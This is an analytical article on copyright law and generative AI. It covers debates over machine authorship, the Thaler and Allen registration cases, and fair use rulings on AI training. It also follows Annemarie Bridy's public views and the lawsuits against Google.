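Gervais disagrees with Bridy on nearly every point. He thinks the claim that all creativity is algorithmic cannot be proved and would not settle the legal question anyway. He also rejects judging a work by whether it passes for human. He cites a test by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, taken from Bridy's 2012 article, in which adults could tell human from computer poetry only 53 percent of the time. Gervais thinks the process of creating the work matters instead. In his view, copyright exists to encourage people to start on something without knowing whether they will end up with a blank page or a great novel, and a machine does not need that encouragement.

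His own test depends on the source of the creative choices in a work. If a person's choices, in the code or in the instructions, show up directly in the output, copyright protects them. Courts should filter out the machine's choices, which belong to the public domain. Random selection does not count as creative either, so copyright would protect very little of the Datatron's melody.

Gervais says that the work made for hire proposal reverses the doctrine. When a film studio is the legal author of a movie, human writers, directors and actors make the creative choices, and the law assigns their work to the company. Bridy would assign to a person a work that no human created. This badly weakens her comparison with corporations, because a corporate author always stands in for human ones.

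He also worries about responsibility. An employer who owns an employee's article is usually liable if it is libelous, but nobody can hold a machine liable. This argument is less persuasive, because Congress could make whoever receives the copyright responsible for the work, and a person who publishes a libel written by software may well be liable already.

At the end of the 2016 essay, Bridy allows that there may be "policy reasons not to proliferate copyrights" and claims only that her amendment would fit the existing doctrine. There could be many such copyrights, since a Datatron running day and night would produce about 35 million songs a year. Each would cover only a tiny share of the possible tunes, as Grimmelmann says of the dice-rolling composer, and anyone else could roll again. But Bridy gives no positive reason in the essay why anybody should own the songs, so she leaves the point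 about incentives unanswered.

### Thaler, Allen and the Copyright Office

The courts have since rejected Bridy's second step. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed a program he called the Creativity Machine as its author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The judges found that many provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's surviving spouse and children, and a transfer of ownership requires a signature. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

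Thaler had also argued that the picture was a work made for hire, with the program as his employee. The court answered that the rule applies only to works of authorship, which need a human creator. Under the statute, an employer such as a corporation is "considered" the author, and the court inferred from that word that Congress had avoided calling employers authors in fact. This is close to Gervais's objection.

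Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture on its own. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. The judges therefore did not decide how much a person has to contribute to be the author.

Jason Allen used Midjourney, an image generator, to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He said that he had entered at least 624 prompts to get the image he wanted, and he then edited it with other software. The US Copyright Office asked him to exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated and refused to register the picture when he would not. In 2024 Allen sued in a federal court in Colorado (*Allen v. Perlmutter*), arguing that the prompts were his own creative work. Under Bridy's proposal he might not have needed that argument, since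 he could have claimed the picture as the person for whom the software made it.

The Office set out its general position in a January 2025 report on copyrightability. It concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors, at least with the technology then generally available. It likened repeated prompting to rolling the dice again. People can still hold copyright in what they contribute, such as a drawing that remains visible in the output, a creative arrangement of generated material or sufficiently creative edits. The Office saw no need for new legislation.

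Bridy addressed her proposal to Congress, so *Thaler* does not rule it out, but adding a line to section 101 would probably no longer be enough. Congress would also have to address section 102, which protects only "original works of authorship," because the D.C. Circuit reads "authorship" there as human authorship too. The amended law might then face a challenge under the Constitution, which lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors." Bridy called who can be an author "ultimately a constitutional question," which the D.C. Circuit did not decide.

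## Bridy's public views on generative AI

In her articles on authorship, Bridy asked who owns what software makes. Many lawsuits over generative AI concern an earlier step, when developers copy existing works to train AI models. Google is a defendant in several, and Bridy is on the legal team that handles its generative AI cases.

She mentioned this on a panel about the lessons of file sharing. In the transcript, *What's Past is Prologue* (2025), by Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, she calls her team "the Swiss Army knife for copyright at Google." The team also advises on new products, works with policy staff on legislation and handles escalated takedown disputes.

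Bridy's fullest remarks on generative AI come from a panel at the University of Colorado on November 7, 2025. Silicon Flatirons published a transcript. The other speakers were Sarah Jeong, a lawyer and an editor at the technology site The Verge; Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association; and Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley. Blake Reid, a law professor at Colorado, moderated.

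Bridy knows this litigation from the inside, but her employer also has a great deal to gain if judges come to share her views.

### Optimism and "domestication"

Jeong began by comparing generative AI's effect on knowledge and culture to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Students use ChatGPT to do their assignments, professors use it to write exam questions, and researchers use it to write and review papers. She thinks people now read less, know less, and find it harder to tell what is real.

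Bridy is more optimistic. She thinks people notice the threatening side of a new technology first, because the benefits take longer to reach most of them. She also doubts that people will stop valuing human creativity or lose their judgment about what is good.

Bridy thinks society will "domesticate" generative AI as it did earlier technologies. A copyright case takes years to reach the Supreme Court, and a product that seemed frightening when the case began may be ordinary by then. She cited Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually, removing some jobs and creating others.

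Jeong agreed that domestication was under way but did not agree that the outcome would be good. She sees Spotify as the domesticated form of file sharing. It divides a pot of money according to what people play, which rewards anyone who can upload cheap filler. She compared this to fast fashion, which people buy because it is cheap and easy to get, even when they know it isn't very good.

Sheffner pointed out that courts had domesticated Napster and Grokster by ruling against them, which left room for licensed services. Samuelson gave Napster more of the credit, because it showed the record labels how people wanted to get music. Bridy had made a similar point on the file-sharing panel, crediting Steve Jobs with persuading the labels to sell single songs for 99 cents. In all three accounts, the public kept the technology but the company that introduced it lost in court. Domestication may be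 a good forecast for AI in general, but a particular defendant could still lose.

### The argument for fair use

A developer trains a language model on enormous amounts of text, from which the model derives statistical patterns. At the 2023 conference, copyright lawyer Andy Gass gave the example of a model learning that "a Friday" is much more likely than "a bookcase" to follow the words "today is." Training requires copying the text, so the developer needs either permission or a defense such as fair use.

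Jeong said that the AI industry had at first believed the Google Books and Perfect 10 rulings would protect it. Bridy replied that no developer thought fair use was a "slam dunk," because nobody who understands the doctrine can be certain about a use that no court has considered. She does think both rulings support the developers. In the second, an appeals court accepted the small preview pictures in Google's image search, despite objections from Perfect 10, the publisher that also sued the card companies.

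Gass infers from cases like these that courts tend to allow copying that the public never sees if it helps create a new product whose output does not itself infringe. Jeong thinks the earlier cases were different because those services were valuable to their users. A member of the Colorado audience raised a narrower difference, that Google Books directed readers to books they could then buy.

On the file-sharing panel, Bridy argued more strongly for AI. She had read that a large settlement by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was generative AI's "Napster moment," but she thought the comparison was poor. She argued that file sharing distributed existing songs and so had no good claim to be transformative, whereas generative AI is a general-purpose technology that can help people make new works. She called its use of copyrighted works "highly transformative."

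Bobby Rosenbloom, a lawyer who negotiates music licenses for online services, saw a difference that favors copyright owners. Earlier technologies threatened the way music reached listeners, he said, but generative AI competes with the music itself. Howie Singer, who advises the record industry's trade group, added that the industry had lost several file-sharing cases before it won *Grokster*. Bridy answered that the industry had beaten Napster right away, though she agreed that nobody knew how the AI cases would end.

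### What the courts have decided

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had still not settled the question in November 2026. Neither of the two June 2025 trial court rulings that Bridy relied on was a complete victory for developers.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026.

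Bridy rightly complained that some reporters had taken the settlement to mean that training was not fair use. But she described the remaining dispute as "only about copies that Anthropic retained as a library." She didn't mention that the books were pirated or that Alsup had already rejected fair use for the library, facts that help explain why Anthropic paid so much.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had argued their case badly. He thought training would usually not be fair use, according to a scorecard by Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah. He worried mainly that a model could flood the market with works that compete with the ones it was trained on. The result in *Kadrey* therefore supports Bridy's position much more than the reasoning does.

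On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to decide whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use. It held that Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. Ross had used them to train a program that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, according to TechSpot's 2026 report on the ruling.

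Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's program was not generative and competed directly with Westlaw. A chatbot developer can therefore try to distinguish the case, but that will be harder if Mills is right that the court rejected fair use wherever a market for training licenses exists or is emerging. The ruling does not bind the California courts where authors are suing Google.

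The next big decision may come in the consolidated cases against OpenAI, which include one brought by *The New York Times*. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article by the technology trade group CCIA, calls them the most important opportunity so far to resolve the question. The Justice Department has filed a brief in support of fair use, according to Techdirt's *fair use* page.

### The lawsuits against Google

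Authors and visual artists have been suing Google over AI training since 2023. Their case has mostly been about whether they can sue as a class, which Judge Eumi K. Lee considered at a hearing in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) explains that Google already has broad licenses for much of the content on its platforms, so class members might not all have the same claim.

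The judge had not ruled by October 19. By then, seven textbook authors had asked to join the case and lead a group of their own. Both Google and the existing plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the request. Google argued that ownership, licensing and damages need separate proof for every work, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026). A hearing on the request is due on January 6, 2027.

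Another group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, sued Google and five other AI companies. A judge told the writers to bring separate lawsuits, Law360 reported in *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

In July 2026, publishers filed another class action, alleging that Google trained its Gemini models on works they had supplied for Google Books, Play Books and Google Scholar (Southern, 2026, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*). Bridy praised the Google Books decision in 2013 and still relies on it. If the allegation is true, a court will have to decide whether a company that received books for one purpose may use them for a very different one.

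None of these suits appears to have produced a fair use ruling yet. In a European case about the answers Gemini gives, an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded in November 2026 that Gemini may infringe copyright when it reproduces recognizable parts of news articles or gets around paywalls, according to Slashdot's *EU Court Advisor Warns Google AI Chatbot May Breach Copyright Rules* (2026).

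### Where to put the guardrails

A model can also produce something that looks like a copyrighted work. Bridy applies *Sony*, the Betamax case, to this problem. Generative AI has "substantial non-infringing uses," so she thinks it should stay available even if some people can make it infringe by trying hard enough. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* four months later strengthened that argument. But *Sony* was about a manufacturer's liability for its customers' copying and does not excuse copying by the developer itself.

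Developers use guardrails, which are filters that block certain requests or outputs. Jeong thought the AI companies' guardrails were strangely low. Bridy was more concerned about where in the process to put them.

Bridy prefers to check for copyright infringement when users publish a work, as YouTube's Content ID does, rather than when they generate it. An image generator that refuses to draw a copyrighted character stops people who want to sell unlicensed merchandise, but also anyone who wants to make a parody or commentary, which may be fair use. She argued that an upload can threaten the market for the original, and that users whose videos are flagged can claim fair use. She made an exception for sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images, which she thinks no tool should ever generate.

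Bridy compared an image generator to a pen. Nobody would forbid people to draw a copyrighted character with a pen, but what they do with the drawing may matter a lot legally. She sees no copyright harm when someone makes a picture at home and perhaps never uses it.

Bridy found support in the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, which he based on a photograph. The Court considered only the licensing of one portrait to a magazine, where it competed with the photograph, and gave no opinion on Warhol's making of the series. She takes this to mean that courts should judge each use of a picture separately.

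This is a good argument against blocking every picture of a character, but the pen analogy has limits. A private picture is still a copy, so it can infringe unless fair use or another exception covers it. Unlike a pen, an image generator supplies the drawing, often for a fee, and the user can then post it on a site that has nothing like Content ID.

Jeong objected that many users think of the output as the robot's speech rather than treating AI as a pen, especially when they talk to a chatbot with its own persona. Bridy replied that this depends on the product. She said people using a therapy bot will feel that they are talking to someone else, but an artist may use AI to develop ideas and never put its output in the finished work.

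Sheffner thought copyright owners were most likely to win where they could show infringing outputs. Three members of his association had sued Midjourney and MiniMax, image and video companies whose tools, he said, had no guardrails against producing famous characters. Samuelson agreed that such pictures looked more like infringement than most outputs. She was more skeptical of plaintiffs who feed a model their own work and then ask for something similar. Bridy had accepted on the file-sharing panel that infringing outputs might make a legal difference, and had pointed out that neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* involved any.

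Jeong also criticized Google for not making wider use of SynthID, its invisible watermark for AI-generated content. Bridy said that every picture from Google's image generator carries it. Jeong replied that when The Verge reviewed Google's Pixel phone, the phone's camera could add AI-generated material to a photo without the watermark. Bridy did not settle that point, but said that SynthID "isn't a copyright management tool." The watermark can show that software made a picture, but its presence or absence does not show whether the picture infringes copyright.

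Bridy supports some new controls on AI outputs. She sees a growing consensus that people should control digital copies of their faces and voices, as the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would allow. But she wants exceptions for parody and free speech. She would also keep this right out of the Copyright Act, because a person's likeness is a fact and copyright does not protect facts.

### Do scientific uses matter?

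When someone in the Colorado audience asked what progress in science and the arts should mean, Bridy said people were paying too much attention to chatbots. She claimed that the language models behind them also contribute to protein research, drug discovery and weather prediction. When Reid asked whether the copyright lawsuits were all about chatbots, Bridy replied that the scientific models had also taken in "huge amounts of copyrighted content," and that some were the same models adapted for other purposes.

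Her claim is too broad. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, was trained on decades of weather data, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was trained on databases of protein structures and sequences. Neither is a language model, and copyright does not protect the facts in their training data. The claim is more plausible for scientific tools built on a general-purpose language model.

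The transcript attributes the next remark to Bridy, but it is probably Reid's, because it answers her. The speaker said that developers of specialized models often license the copyrighted works they use. If so, a ruling against unlicensed training would do less damage to science than Bridy suggested. Her own reading of the Warhol decision also weakens her point. If courts should judge each use separately, the benefits of weather forecasting do not help to justify a chatbot.

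### Google's June 2026 policy paper

On June 25, 2026, Google published a policy paper by Kent Walker, its president of global affairs. According to beSpacific, Walker argued that governments should regulate what AI produces rather than its training data. This position conflicts with laws in Colorado and California that focus on disclosure about training data. Digital Content Next, a publishers' group, rejects the idea that copyright owners should have to opt out of training, arguing that copyright "is not an opt-out regime."

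The paper appeared under Walker's name, and there is no sign that Bridy worked on it. Both prefer to deal with problems after training. But Walker would regulate outputs in general, while Bridy argued that for copyright, it is often too early to step in even when a model produces an output.

Bridy also sounds less certain than Walker. According to Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026), Walker insists that training is fair use under American law. Bridy called the case for fair use strong, but told the Colorado audience that nobody can be sure about a new use until a court has ruled. The Third Circuit's decision against Ross, three months after Walker's paper, suggests she was right to be cautious.
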